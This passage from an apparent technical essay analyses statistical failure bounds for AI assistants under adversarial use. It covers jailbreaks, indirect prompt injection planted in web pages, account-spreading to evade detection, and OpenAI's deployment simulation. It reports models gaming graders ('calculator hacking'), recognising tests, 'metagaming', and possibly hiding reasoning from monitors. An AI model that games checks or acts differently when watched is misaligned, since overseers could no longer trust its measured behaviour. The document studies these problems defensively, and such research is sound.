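They call this the aggregate risk, and it can be high even when every pᵢ is low. The assistant's target of 1 in 100,000 allows 100 failures a day, and at that rate the chance of a day with none is less than 1 in 10^43. To keep the chance of any failure in a year below 1%, the developer could aim for an expected 0.01 failures over 3.65 billion conversations, a rate of 1 in 365 billion. Even if benign users never caused a failure, s would then have to be below 1 in 365 million. The formula still works at these levels, but nobody could establish such a low value of s by testing.

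The bound can become infinite when harm varies in size. Suppose the developer measures the damage from each conversation in dollars instead of scoring failure as 0 or 1. The derivation still holds, with s now the greatest expected damage from any input. If the damage has no upper limit, s is infinite, and so is the bound for every ε above zero, even if only one conversation in a century is adversarial. The theory of linear-vacuous mixtures avoids this by defining gambles as bounded. Watson and Holmes also assume bounded losses. They say that one can always cap losses in practice, and suggest the GDP of the United States as a cap on financial losses.

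A cap makes the bound finite, but the bound can still be too large to be useful. If the worst conversation could cause $1 billion of damage, an ε of 1 in 1,000 gives a bound of more than $1 million per conversation, or about $10 trillion a day. The daily figure is the cap multiplied by the number of adversarial conversations.

I think it is better to give a separate guarantee for each kind of failure, still scored 0 or 1. Revealing a customer's address and giving usable instructions for a weapon would each have their own b and s. The developer might accept 100 failures a day of a mild kind while trying to rule out a severe kind altogether. This doesn't settle how bad the severe kind is, but a guess about an extreme loss would no longer determine the guarantees for other kinds of failure.

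### Who bears the failures

An ordinary user mostly cares about b. Someone who has ten conversations a day for a year faces about a 0.4% chance of at least one failure, regardless of how many attackers use the service. People harmed by someone else's use of the assistant may never have used it themselves. They care about εa, or more exactly the number of successful attacks. The two groups overlap when an attacker gets the assistant to reveal an ordinary user's address.

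Third parties have a particular reason to distrust a failure rate, because extra benign traffic can lower it without making the public any safer. Suppose the developer adds a feature that suggests subject lines for emails, and it handles 90 million benign requests a day. If every request counts as a case, the total rises to 100 million, and the 10,000 adversarial conversations become 1 case in 10,000. With s = 1 and the same b, the bound improves almost tenfold, from about 1.001 in 1,000 to 1.01 in 10,000, but the expected number of failures it allows rises from 10,010 a day to 10,100. Stating the greatest expected number of adversarial failures a day, which is εs multiplied by the number of cases, avoids this problem because extra benign traffic doesn't change that number.

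### The objection that averaging hides a total failure under attack

Dilution with benign traffic is one form of a broader complaint about mixed guarantees, which is that multiplying by ε can make a system look safe even if it never withstands an attack. If ε is 1 in 1,000,000 and s is 1, the bound is about 2 in 1,000,000. This meets a target of 1 in 100,000, although every attacker may succeed at the first attempt.

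Very different assistants can share one bound. Each of these allows about 110 failures a day in 10 million conversations:

| Assistant | b | ε | s | Benign failures a day | Adversarial failures a day, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists most attacks, many attackers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
| Resists no attacks, few attackers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
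| Resists nearly all attacks, more ordinary errors | 10.9 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 109 | 1 |

The assistant that resists no attacks depends entirely on ε staying small, but its weakness may make ε grow. Once people learn that a method always works, more of them have a reason to try it. If the adversarial fraction rose to 1 in 1,000, the possible total would go from 110 failures a day to 10,010. The bound does not account for this effect because ε is fixed and independent of s in the formula.

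A developer can report b, s and ε separately rather than publishing only the total, and anyone can then recalculate the bound with a different ε. Biometric certification already works somewhat like this, with one limit for ordinary impostors and another for deliberate attacks. A regulator could also set a ceiling on s that applies however rare attackers are.

Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed a similar compromise in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. The statistician considers only procedures whose maximum risk is within a set amount of the lowest achievable maximum, then picks the one with the lowest average risk under a distribution suggested by past experience. For an assistant, this would mean setting a ceiling on s and choosing the model with the smallest b among those that stay within it.

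Setting a ceiling on s is closely related to discounting by ε. According to *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026), Hodges and Lehmann showed that their rule is equivalent to minimizing the worst average risk over an ε-contamination class, for some ε that depends on the ceiling. Their result applies to estimating a quantity from a noisy measurement, where there is a continuous range of procedures to choose from. A developer choosing among a few finished models has no such range, so a model that is best under some ceiling may not be best for any ε. Still, the result suggests that a person who sets a ceiling on s is often implicitly assuming something about how common attackers are.

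Suppose the developer can release a standard version with b at 1 in 1,000,000 and s = 1, or a cautious version with b at 5 in 1,000,000 and s = 0.01. With 10,000 adversarial conversations a day, the standard version may fail 10,010 times and the cautious version about 150 times. With only ten adversarial conversations a day, the standard version is better, with about 20 failures to the cautious version's 50. The two figures are equal at about 40 adversarial conversations a day, an ε of roughly 1 in 250,000. Choosing the version with the least bad worst case is what Blanchet and colleagues call distributionally robust optimization.

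Separate reporting therefore answers the concealment part of the objection. It doesn't answer someone who thinks a model that always fails under attack is unacceptable at any ε. That person wants an upper bound on s, and no mixed guarantee can replace one, however honestly reported.

### Where the mixed form is informative and where it is vacuous

The mixed form helps most when the failure rate under attack, s, is high or unknown, the failure rate for benign users, b, is low, and attackers are rare. It then limits the failure rate across all users, even without evidence about how well the model resists attack. Neither pure standard can do this. With s = 1, almost all of that limit comes from ε, the share of attackers, so the guarantee is only as credible as the evidence for ε.

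In two extreme cases, a pure standard does about as well as the mixed one. If s is close to b, the mixed bound is only slightly lower than s, by (1 − ε)(s − b), so the developer can promise s for every possible population and leave ε out. If εs is far below b, as it would be for the standard version with one adversarial conversation a week, the mixed bound is practically equal to b.

The bound can also be correct but useless. When s = 1, the bound is at least ε, so it can't meet a target of 1 in 100,000 for any service where more than 1 conversation in 100,000 is adversarial, however well the model treats ordinary users. When the developer has no evidence about ε, the only safe value is 1, and the bound equals s. Even with good evidence about ε, the bound is close to s on a website that offers a prize to anyone who can break its model, because nearly all its visitors are attackers.

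## Who counts as adversarial, and in what unit

An adversarial fraction ε, such as 1 in 1,000, has no definite meaning until the developer decides who counts as adversarial and whether to count accounts, conversations or messages. The choice of unit alone can change ε by a factor of almost 50.

### Four meanings of "adversarial"

People use the word for at least four things:

- an intent to harm someone;
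- an intent to defeat safeguards, such as the model's refusals or the filters around it;
- a breach of the developer's usage policy;
- an input that causes a failure, whatever its author wanted.

These meanings give different answers for four people who might use a chat assistant:

| Person | Intends harm | Intends to defeat safeguards | Breaches the policy | Causes a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
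| Curious user trying a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets round refusals) | No | Yes | Yes | If the jailbreak still works |
| Hired tester | No | Yes | No, if authorized | If the attack works |
| Criminal asking innocuous-looking questions | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
| Honest user whose document contains instructions planted by someone else | No | No | No | If the assistant obeys them |

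The last column can't serve as the definition because it makes the guarantee circular. If every conversation that ends in a failure counts as adversarial, then b is 0, a is 1 and ε is the failure rate the developer wanted to bound.

Defining adversarial use as any breach of policy covers too much. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization", which separates the curious user from the hired tester. But it also forbids erotic chats and handing in AI-assisted work without permission. If 2% of conversations were essays of that kind, ε would be at least 2% and the bound with s = 1 would exceed 1 in 50, even though the students weren't trying to get past any safeguards. This ε would also change whenever the company edited the policy. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, the current text takes effect on November 12, 2026,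 so a request that was benign the day before could become adversarial that day.

Defining adversarial use by intent to harm is too narrow, and it makes the bound look better than it is. Suppose 10,000 of the assistant's 10 million daily conversations are attempts to defeat its safeguards, 6,000 by curious people and 4,000 by people who mean harm. If only the 4,000 count as adversarial, the curious people join the benign population. If their jailbreaks work half the time, they add 3,000 failures a day to the 10 from other benign users, and b rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 3 in 10,000. With s = 1, the bound still falls from about 10,010 failures a day to about 7,010. But the lower figure assumes that the curious people's jailbreaks will keep working only half the time. Once somebody posts one that always works, the curious people will use it too, and the total can return to 10,010.

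The formula holds for any division of users into two groups, as long as the developer measures b on everyone in the benign group. The useful division is between people whose inputs can be predicted from past traffic and people who change their inputs to whatever works. Anyone trying to defeat a safeguard belongs in the second group, whatever their motive. The US standards agency NIST (2025) draws a similar line in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It defines "misuse enablement" as deliberately circumventing the owner's technical restrictions on a system's use, and the definition does not depend on the attacker's purpose.

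This makes both the curious user and the hired tester adversarial, but the developer knows which accounts do authorized testing and can leave them out of the population. If they stayed in, a script making 40,000 attempts in a day would raise ε about fivefold.

The criminal is harder to classify. If he disguises a request that the assistant would refuse if he stated it plainly, he is trying to defeat a safeguard and counts as adversarial. If he only asks how international bank transfers work and gets an answer that no rule forbids, nothing has failed, and he counts as benign despite his plans. A guarantee about failures doesn't cover harm that someone does with permitted answers.

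People also switch between benign and adversarial behavior. Someone may ask for a former colleague's address without knowing that a rule forbids it, then invent a medical emergency after the assistant refuses. The first request is benign and the rest are adversarial if we count messages, but the whole exchange is one adversarial case if we count conversations.

### Instructions planted by someone else

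Classifying users as benign or adversarial isn't enough when an assistant reads web pages and documents. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker, who may not have an account with the service, hides instructions in material the assistant reads for an honest user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent (a model that acts for the user), and an outside source with no authority to direct the agent. If the developer treated only users as possible adversaries, these failures would all count toward b, and attackers could raise b whenever they liked.

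A better rule is to count a case as adversarial if anyone who wrote part of the input was trying to make the system fail. The conversation then belongs to A even though the user is honest. Huber's model may not fit cases with planted pages, because those pages don't reach conversations at random. A page about mortgages mostly reaches conversations about mortgages, and could make a large share of them adversarial. The total variation model allows this, and its bound of b + εs is almost the same as Huber's.

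The motives behind planted instructions vary. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. With two other sources, they confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. About 4,100 were meant to protect data, for example by forbidding AI training on a page. About 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling any AI to include a certain word in its reply. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. A site owner who sets a trap for bots wants to redirect an AI system but may have no wish to harm the person whose assistant opens the page. In the paper's tests, 13 models obeyed planted instructions at most 8% of the time.

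Their counts also depend heavily on the unit. A template containing a request for a story about some topic appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts (roughly, websites). Another, containing an instruction to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. The story template is about 1.4 times as common when counted by page, but the repeating template is about 500 times as common when counted by host. Neither count measures the share of conversations in which an assistant encounters such a text, because people don't open web pages at random.

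### Accounts with more than one kind of user

So far each account has belonged to one person with one purpose, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes many accounts for which this isn't true. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and warns that they are not typical misuse, so we can't use them to estimate ε.

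Several cases involve stolen API keys, the password-like strings that a customer's software uses to reach the model. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys during break-ins at several companies, then used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. In another case, a lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that his traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Such an account carries both the customer's requests and the attacker's, so labeling the whole account benign or adversarial misclassifies some of them.

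One account can also serve many users. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to an account that looked like a single user. A reseller was using the account to relay messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic describes the people in its biology cases as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm, although they or their suppliers had evaded its regional restrictions.

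The closest example to the criminal who asks innocuous-looking questions is a dating-app fraud. The studio behind it used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions to the model read like ordinary role play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. A developer who scored messages one at a time would find almost nothing wrong, but could recognize the fraud by examining the whole account. The choice of unit therefore affects which failures a developer can count, as well as how many.

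The largest numbers come from illicit distillation, which Anthropic defines as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another model without authorization. Anthropic attributes the campaigns below to Chinese companies. The last column gives exchanges per account per day, assuming every account was active throughout.

| Company, according to Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
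|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Peak day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

Whether these exchanges are adversarial depends on the kind of failure. Some of the campaigns used prompts designed to make Claude reveal its raw reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep from users. Those prompts are adversarial if the failure is revealing that reasoning. But the campaigns mostly targeted skills such as coding and data analysis, so most of the exchanges may well be benign if the failure is giving weapons instructions. The developer therefore needs a separate ε for each kind of failure, just as it needs a separate b and s.

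In the Moonshot case, the account holder and the author of the input were also different. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. The accounts were fraudulent, but the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model and may have only wanted help with their code.

### From accounts to messages

Suppose a share q of accounts is adversarial. These accounts send m messages each on average, and the rest send n each. Out of N accounts, the adversarial ones send qmN messages and the others send (1 − q)nN. The adversarial fraction of messages is therefore

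ε = qm / (qm + (1 − q)n).

With q = 0.1%, m = 500 and n = 10, the adversarial share of messages is 0.5 / (0.5 + 9.99), or about 4.8%. Converting from accounts to messages multiplies the odds of being adversarial by m/n, which is 50, so odds of 1 to 999 become 50 to 999. A developer who put the 0.1% into a bound on failures per message would understate the adversarial term by a factor of 48.

The failure rates have to use the same unit as ε. If b is 1 in 1,000,000 messages and the worst message succeeds 1% of the time, the mixed bound is about 4.8 failures per 10,000 messages. An adversarial account with 500 independent tries has a better than 99% chance of at least one success, so the bound on the share of accounts with any failure is about 1 in 1,000. Both bounds are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the unit could easily mistake one for the other.

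A few automated accounts can dominate the average m. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts are adversarial, and 999 of those send 10 messages each while the other sends 490,010. The average is still 500 and ε is still 4.8%, but removing that one account would reduce ε to 0.1%.

The formula also treats each account as entirely adversarial or entirely benign, so it leaves out attacks made with stolen keys. Suppose a million honest customers send 10 messages each, and thieves use stolen keys to send 500 more from each of 100 customer accounts. About 0.5% of messages are then adversarial, even though no attacker has opened an account.

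### Grouping messages by user

If one message from an account is an attack, the next one probably is too, so messages are not the independent draws that Huber's model assumes. Qiao and Valiant (2017) exploit this dependence in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* by keeping each user's data together.

One example is learning which words people mean when they make a certain typing error on a phone. No one person supplies enough data to learn this, and a few people may want to embarrass whoever is collecting it. In the model, every user supplies a batch of at least k samples. A share q of users may supply any data, even data chosen after seeing everyone else's, while the good users draw their samples from nearly the same distribution.

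Qiao and Valiant show that if the good users share exactly the same distribution, the best achievable error is of order q/√k, however many users take part. Without grouping, it would be of order q.

Coin flips illustrate where the √k comes from. Suppose every good user flips the same fair coin 100 times. Nearly all of them will report between 40 and 60 heads, so an adversarial user who reports 100 stands out, and the analyst can discard that user's whole batch. To avoid this, the adversarial user must report no more than about 60 heads, which shifts the batch by 10 percentage points instead of 50. If 1% of users do this, they move the overall average by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if they could report 100 heads unnoticed. The analyst needs to know which flips came from the same user to catch the extreme batches, because no single head would look suspicious in an unsorted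 pile.

Good users are rarely identical. Qiao and Valiant point out that some people have wider fingers and make different typing errors. They let each good user's distribution differ from the target by up to η, which adds an error of order η. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) makes a similar allowance.

Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches*, extend the model to averages of many measurements at once. In one version, the true average for each good user may lie up to √α away from the target. With N users and d measurements per sample, the error is then of order

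√(q/k) + √(d/(kN)) + √α.

The first term comes from adversarial users and shrinks as each user supplies more data. The second is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the total amount of data grows. The third comes from differences among good users, and more data does not remove it. The square roots of q and α appear because the samples, unlike coin flips, may include rare extreme values.

The other version is closer to planted instructions and stolen keys. An adversary controls a share q of users completely and, after reading all the data, also replaces a share α of each good user's samples. Aliakbarpour and colleagues say their work is the first to estimate high-dimensional averages under both kinds of corruption, and they achieve an error of order √α. They also outline a way to search for workable values of q and α when these are unknown, using only a logarithmic factor more data.

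As a rough example, suppose a single measurement has a standard deviation of 1, 1% of users are adversarial and each user supplies 400 samples. With many users and no other corruption, the adversarial users can shift the estimate by about 0.005, compared with 0.1 if the samples were not grouped by user. If the adversary can also replace one of each honest user's 400 samples, the error rises to about 0.05. In the worst case, then, tampering with 0.25% of each honest user's data can cause about ten times as much error as the adversarial users do.

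### One person with many accounts

These results treat each batch as one person's data, an assumption that *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) states explicitly. A service can group messages by account, but it may not know which accounts belong to the same person.

In the example with a million accounts, the 1,000 adversarial ones send 500,000 messages in total. If their owners spread the same messages over 50,000 accounts, each account sends 10, like an honest one. The adversarial share of messages stays at 4.8%, but the adversarial share of accounts rises from 0.1% to 4.8%. With k = 10 and ignoring constants, the best achievable error rises from about 0.03% to 1.5%, compared with about 4.8% without grouping. Grouping therefore reduces the error by a factor of only about 3, down from about 150 before the attackers spread their messages.

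The distillation campaigns suggest that this is practical. The accounts in the Moonshot case averaged about six exchanges a day, which would not look unusual for an ordinary user. Anthropic forbids creating multiple accounts to avoid detection, but attackers can ignore the rule. When the company banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

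Grouping by user works only as well as the service can tie accounts to people, for example through identity checks. If at least half of the accounts are adversarial, grouping can't help. As Qiao and Valiant explain, the adversary can then invent a population as large and as consistent as the real one, and no one can tell from the data which is real.

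## Measuring the benign failure rate from mixed traffic

To measure b, the failure rate for benign users, a developer usually starts with logs of real use. These logs contain attacks, not all of them labelled. The developer can still put an upper limit on b that barely depends on how common the attacks are.

### Bounds on b from the observed rate

Let r be the failure rate across the whole log. Some failures came from benign cases and the rest from adversarial ones, so

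r = (1 − ε)b + εa,

where a is the rate at which the attacks in the log succeeded. Solving for b gives

b = (r − εa) / (1 − ε).

The developer doesn't know a, but it must lie between 0 and 1. If every attack failed, b is as large as it can be, and if every attack succeeded, b is as small as it can be. Therefore

(r − ε) / (1 − ε) ≤ b ≤ r / (1 − ε),

with zero as the lower limit whenever r is below ε.

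Suppose the assistant with 10 million conversations a day has an overall failure rate r of 2 in 100,000, or 200 failures a day, and an adversarial share ε of 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 conversations a day. The benign failure rate b is then at most 2.002 in 100,000, which is almost equal to r. It could be as low as zero, because the adversarial conversations would account for all 200 failures if 2% of them caused a failure.

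Even if 1 conversation in 10 were adversarial, the upper limit would be only 2.2 in 100,000. A rough ceiling on ε is therefore enough for b, although the adversarial term εs still grows in proportion to ε. Putting the upper limit into the mixed guarantee gives

failure rate ≤ r + εs,

provided that ε is the same in the log and in the period the guarantee covers. This counts past attacks twice, once in r and once in εs, but the excess is never more than r.

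The missing lower limit makes it hard for a developer to compare two models. If the observed rate doubles after an update, from 2 to 4 in 100,000, the new model may be worse for ordinary users, or someone may have published a jailbreak. The rates alone fit either explanation. The observed rate is more informative when r is well above ε. If r is 5 in 1,000 and ε is the same, b must be between about 4 and 5 in 1,000.

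The upper limit holds only if the developer counts failures in the whole log. Any filter that deletes suspicious conversations will also delete some benign ones that resemble attacks, such as a nurse's questions about lethal doses. If the assistant fails more often in those conversations, the failure rate in the remaining log will understate b.

The limit also relies on Huber's assumption that adversaries add cases without replacing benign ones. In the total variation model, b can be as high as r + ε. Here that is 1.02 in 1,000, about 50 times the limit in Huber's model. Account thieves could produce the larger figure if they happened to take over the accounts whose owners would have run into the failures.

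In practice, r is estimated from a sample. If a million independent conversations contain 20 failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on r is about 2.9 in 100,000. That limit is 45% above the estimate, while the correction for attackers adds 0.1%. Grading errors can matter even more, because a grader that misses half of all failures halves the estimate, and no adjustment for ε corrects that.

### Conformal prediction with contaminated data

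The same division by 1 − ε appears in conformal prediction. This method replaces the single answer of any predictive model with a set of answers, with a guarantee that the set misses the true one with probability at most α.

Suppose a company uses a model to predict how many minutes a support call will last. The company takes 999 past calls that the model did not train on, works out how far off each prediction was, and sorts these errors by size. For an allowed failure rate of α = 10%, it finds the 900th smallest error, say 16.4 minutes, and predicts that the next call will last within 16.4 minutes of the model's estimate. If the next call is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it falls among the largest 100 at most 10% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model produces wide intervals. But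 the calls must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Now let pranksters make some of the 999 calls. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, apply Huber's model to the past cases and ask how often the interval misses when the new case is clean. If the cases are independent and the model-fitting procedure ignores their order, the error rate is at most

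α / (1 − ε).

If α is 10% and 5% of the past calls are contaminated, at most 10.5% of genuine calls fall outside their intervals. A company that needs this rate to be at most 10% can set α to 9.5%.

The extra error is proportional to α, so the result is particularly useful for small error rates. With α at 1 in 1,000 and ε at 1%, the limit is 1.01 in 1,000. Barber and colleagues also prove a more general bound based on total variation distance, which gives a limit of about 21 in 1,000 here. The general bound can still be better when some kinds of clean case are missing, as in the takeover of Icelandic accounts.

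Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, point out that the original guarantee of an error rate of at most α still holds for new cases drawn from the same contaminated mixture, but not automatically for the clean ones among them. If the intervals always contain the true value for prank calls, all the permitted errors fall on genuine calls, and the error rate on genuine calls can reach α/(1 − ε).

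The effect on genuine callers depends on what the pranksters do. If their calls last six hours, the 900th smallest error rises, which widens the intervals, and more than 90% of genuine calls fall inside them. If the model predicts the prank calls perfectly, the intervals narrow and miss more genuine calls. An adversary who wants coverage to fall below 90% for genuine callers should therefore supply easy cases. The same applies to a failure log, where adversarial users who never cause a failure lower r to (1 − ε)b, which puts b exactly at its upper limit.

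Intervals that are too cautious are also less informative. In experiments with artificial data in five classes, Clarkson and colleagues gave each label a 20% chance of being replaced at random and aimed for sets that contained the true label 90% of the time. With standard conformal prediction, the sets contained the true label in 95% to 99% of clean cases. A corrected method lowered this to about 92%, and in one experiment it reduced the average set from 2.7 labels to 1.5. The correction requires knowing ε, which Clarkson and colleagues call "not very realistic", though they add that an upper limit may be available in some applications.

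*Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) studies how much contamination can change the length of the intervals. Bad training data shift the model's predictions, and bad calibration data (the past calls in the example) shift the cut-off. More data removes the ordinary sampling error, but the contamination terms remain in the bound. The analysis requires the contaminated share of the calibration data to be smaller than α.

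In the support-call example, suppose the errors on genuine calls follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the company has plenty of data. If 5% of the past calls are contaminated, pranksters can raise the cut-off from 16.4 minutes to 19.4. At 9% they can raise it to about 25, and at 10% they can fill the whole top tenth of the sorted errors and make the interval as wide as they like.

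This is a serious obstacle for safety guarantees, where the target error rate may be 1 in 100,000 and ε may be 1 in 1,000. The limit of α/(1 − ε) still holds, but an adversary could make every prediction set contain every possible answer, so that the sets are never wrong but are useless.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A log gives the failure rate of the model that produced it, but a developer needs b for the next model, ideally before release. OpenAI forecasts this rate with deployment simulation, in which the new model writes fresh replies in old conversations. Williams and colleagues sample uniformly at random from recent traffic to choose which user messages the model answers. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders built on another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then check the replies for each known kind. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic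 and compares the results with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and the other nine mostly concerned misleading conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, OpenAI finalised its forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

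Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts are far from b. GPT-5 produced hateful content on 11.7% of the challenging prompts for that category, but in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies in real use, a difference of about a thousandfold. The challenging prompts were also less reliable than the simulation for predicting whether a new model would be better or worse than the last one. Among the 13 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts gave the correct direction in 7 (54%) and the simulation in 12 (92%).

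That is a large gap, but it comes from only 13 cases. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were in the extremism category, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

A simpler forecast is that each category's rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. But it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So the simulation seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

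Forecasts that are too low are dangerous when they are used to set an upper limit on b. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories, and in five of those the real rate was more than twice the forecast. The largest underestimate was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The previous model's rate of calculator hacking was about a third of the real figure, so it would have been a much better forecast.

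To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its real traffic a second time, in the simulated environment. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly. They suspect that most of the mismatch came from a difference in how the two systems generated replies, and they say they have since fixed that difference.

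Simulation is harder when a model uses tools, because the new model may take actions that the old one never took. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model imitated the tools' responses. A judge built on GPT-5.4 had to choose which of two sessions was real, and guessing would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. The judge picked it 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

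### Evaluation awareness

Williams and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-5.2 recognized tests, which could make the measured b too low. They compared real conversations, simulated ones and traditional alignment tests (artificial situations meant to tempt a model into misbehaving). A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each conversation looked like a test. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade it.

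| Sign of awareness | Real traffic | Simulation | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation looks like a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

The judge relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Since replayed conversations come from real users, they contain few artificial clues.

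The last two rows of the table depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. A model that suspected a test without writing it down would not be counted in either row. Williams and colleagues accept that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. Comparing forecasts with real traffic after release is a further check, because a model that behaved well only in the simulation would fail more often in real use than OpenAI had forecast, as long as the graders could recognize the failures.

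### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. With 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better.

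*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories and found average errors of roughly threefold. WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. But for the six categories most closely tied to multi-step work with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

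Sample size also limits what an auditor can detect. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that failures must occur at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 conversations for a sample of 100,000 to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. WildChat is also mixed traffic that includes jailbreak attempts, so an auditor who replays it must still separate b from r.

### How well the simulation measures b

Deployment simulation doesn't separate attackers from other users, so it estimates r for past traffic, not b. This is acceptable for an upper limit on b, because b is at most r/(1 − ε) however often the replayed attacks succeed. The attackers wrote their messages for the old model, so the replay is weak evidence of how often they would succeed after adapting to the new one.

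Changes in the forecast are harder to interpret. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies, as the simulation had predicted. A developer can't tell from the totals whether the new model became safer for ordinary users or some old jailbreaks stopped working.

OpenAI's rates are also per reply, so a developer has to convert them before using them with an ε measured in conversations. A conversation with ten replies has up to ten times the risk of a single reply.

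The main study excludes API and enterprise traffic and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, which could also bias the estimate. If the excluded traffic made up 30% of all benign use and failed ten times as often as the rest, the true b would be 3.7 times the measured one. b also varies within the included traffic. In the typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although Williams and colleagues note that changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of this.

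A simulation of a million conversations would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. If 200,000 replayed conversations contain no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that r is below about 1.5 in 100,000, so the assistant could still fail 150 times a day. Showing that r is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million conversations without a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, but this can't reveal failures that no old conversation would trigger.

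Suppose a developer replays 200,000 conversations, each with a single reply, and finds four failures, which gives an r of 2 in 100,000. Allowing for chance at 95% confidence raises the limit to about 4.6 in 100,000, and an ε of 1 in 1,000 raises it by only another 0.1%. Also allowing for a forecasting error as large as the one for calculator hacking would multiply the limit by 21, to just under 1 in 1,000, making the benign term about as large as the adversarial term with s = 1. After the release, the developer can measure r on real traffic and drop the factor of 21.

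## How often attacks succeed: repeated, adaptive and shared attempts

Replaying old conversations works for estimating the benign failure rate b because ordinary users mostly keep asking for similar things. When a developer runs a fixed set of attacks against a model, the test measures how often those attacks succeed in a set number of tries. Because attackers change what they send, the failure rate under attack after release, a, may be far higher, and so may s, the failure probability of the worst input.

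Suppose a tester sends 100 different attacks, once each, to two models. On the first model, every attack works 1% of the time. On the second, one attack always works and the other 99 never do. If one attack succeeds, the measured success rate is 1%, which fits either model. But attackers can beat the first model by repeating their attempts, and the second by copying the one attack that works, which raises their success rate on that model to 100%.

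### Repeating a request

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

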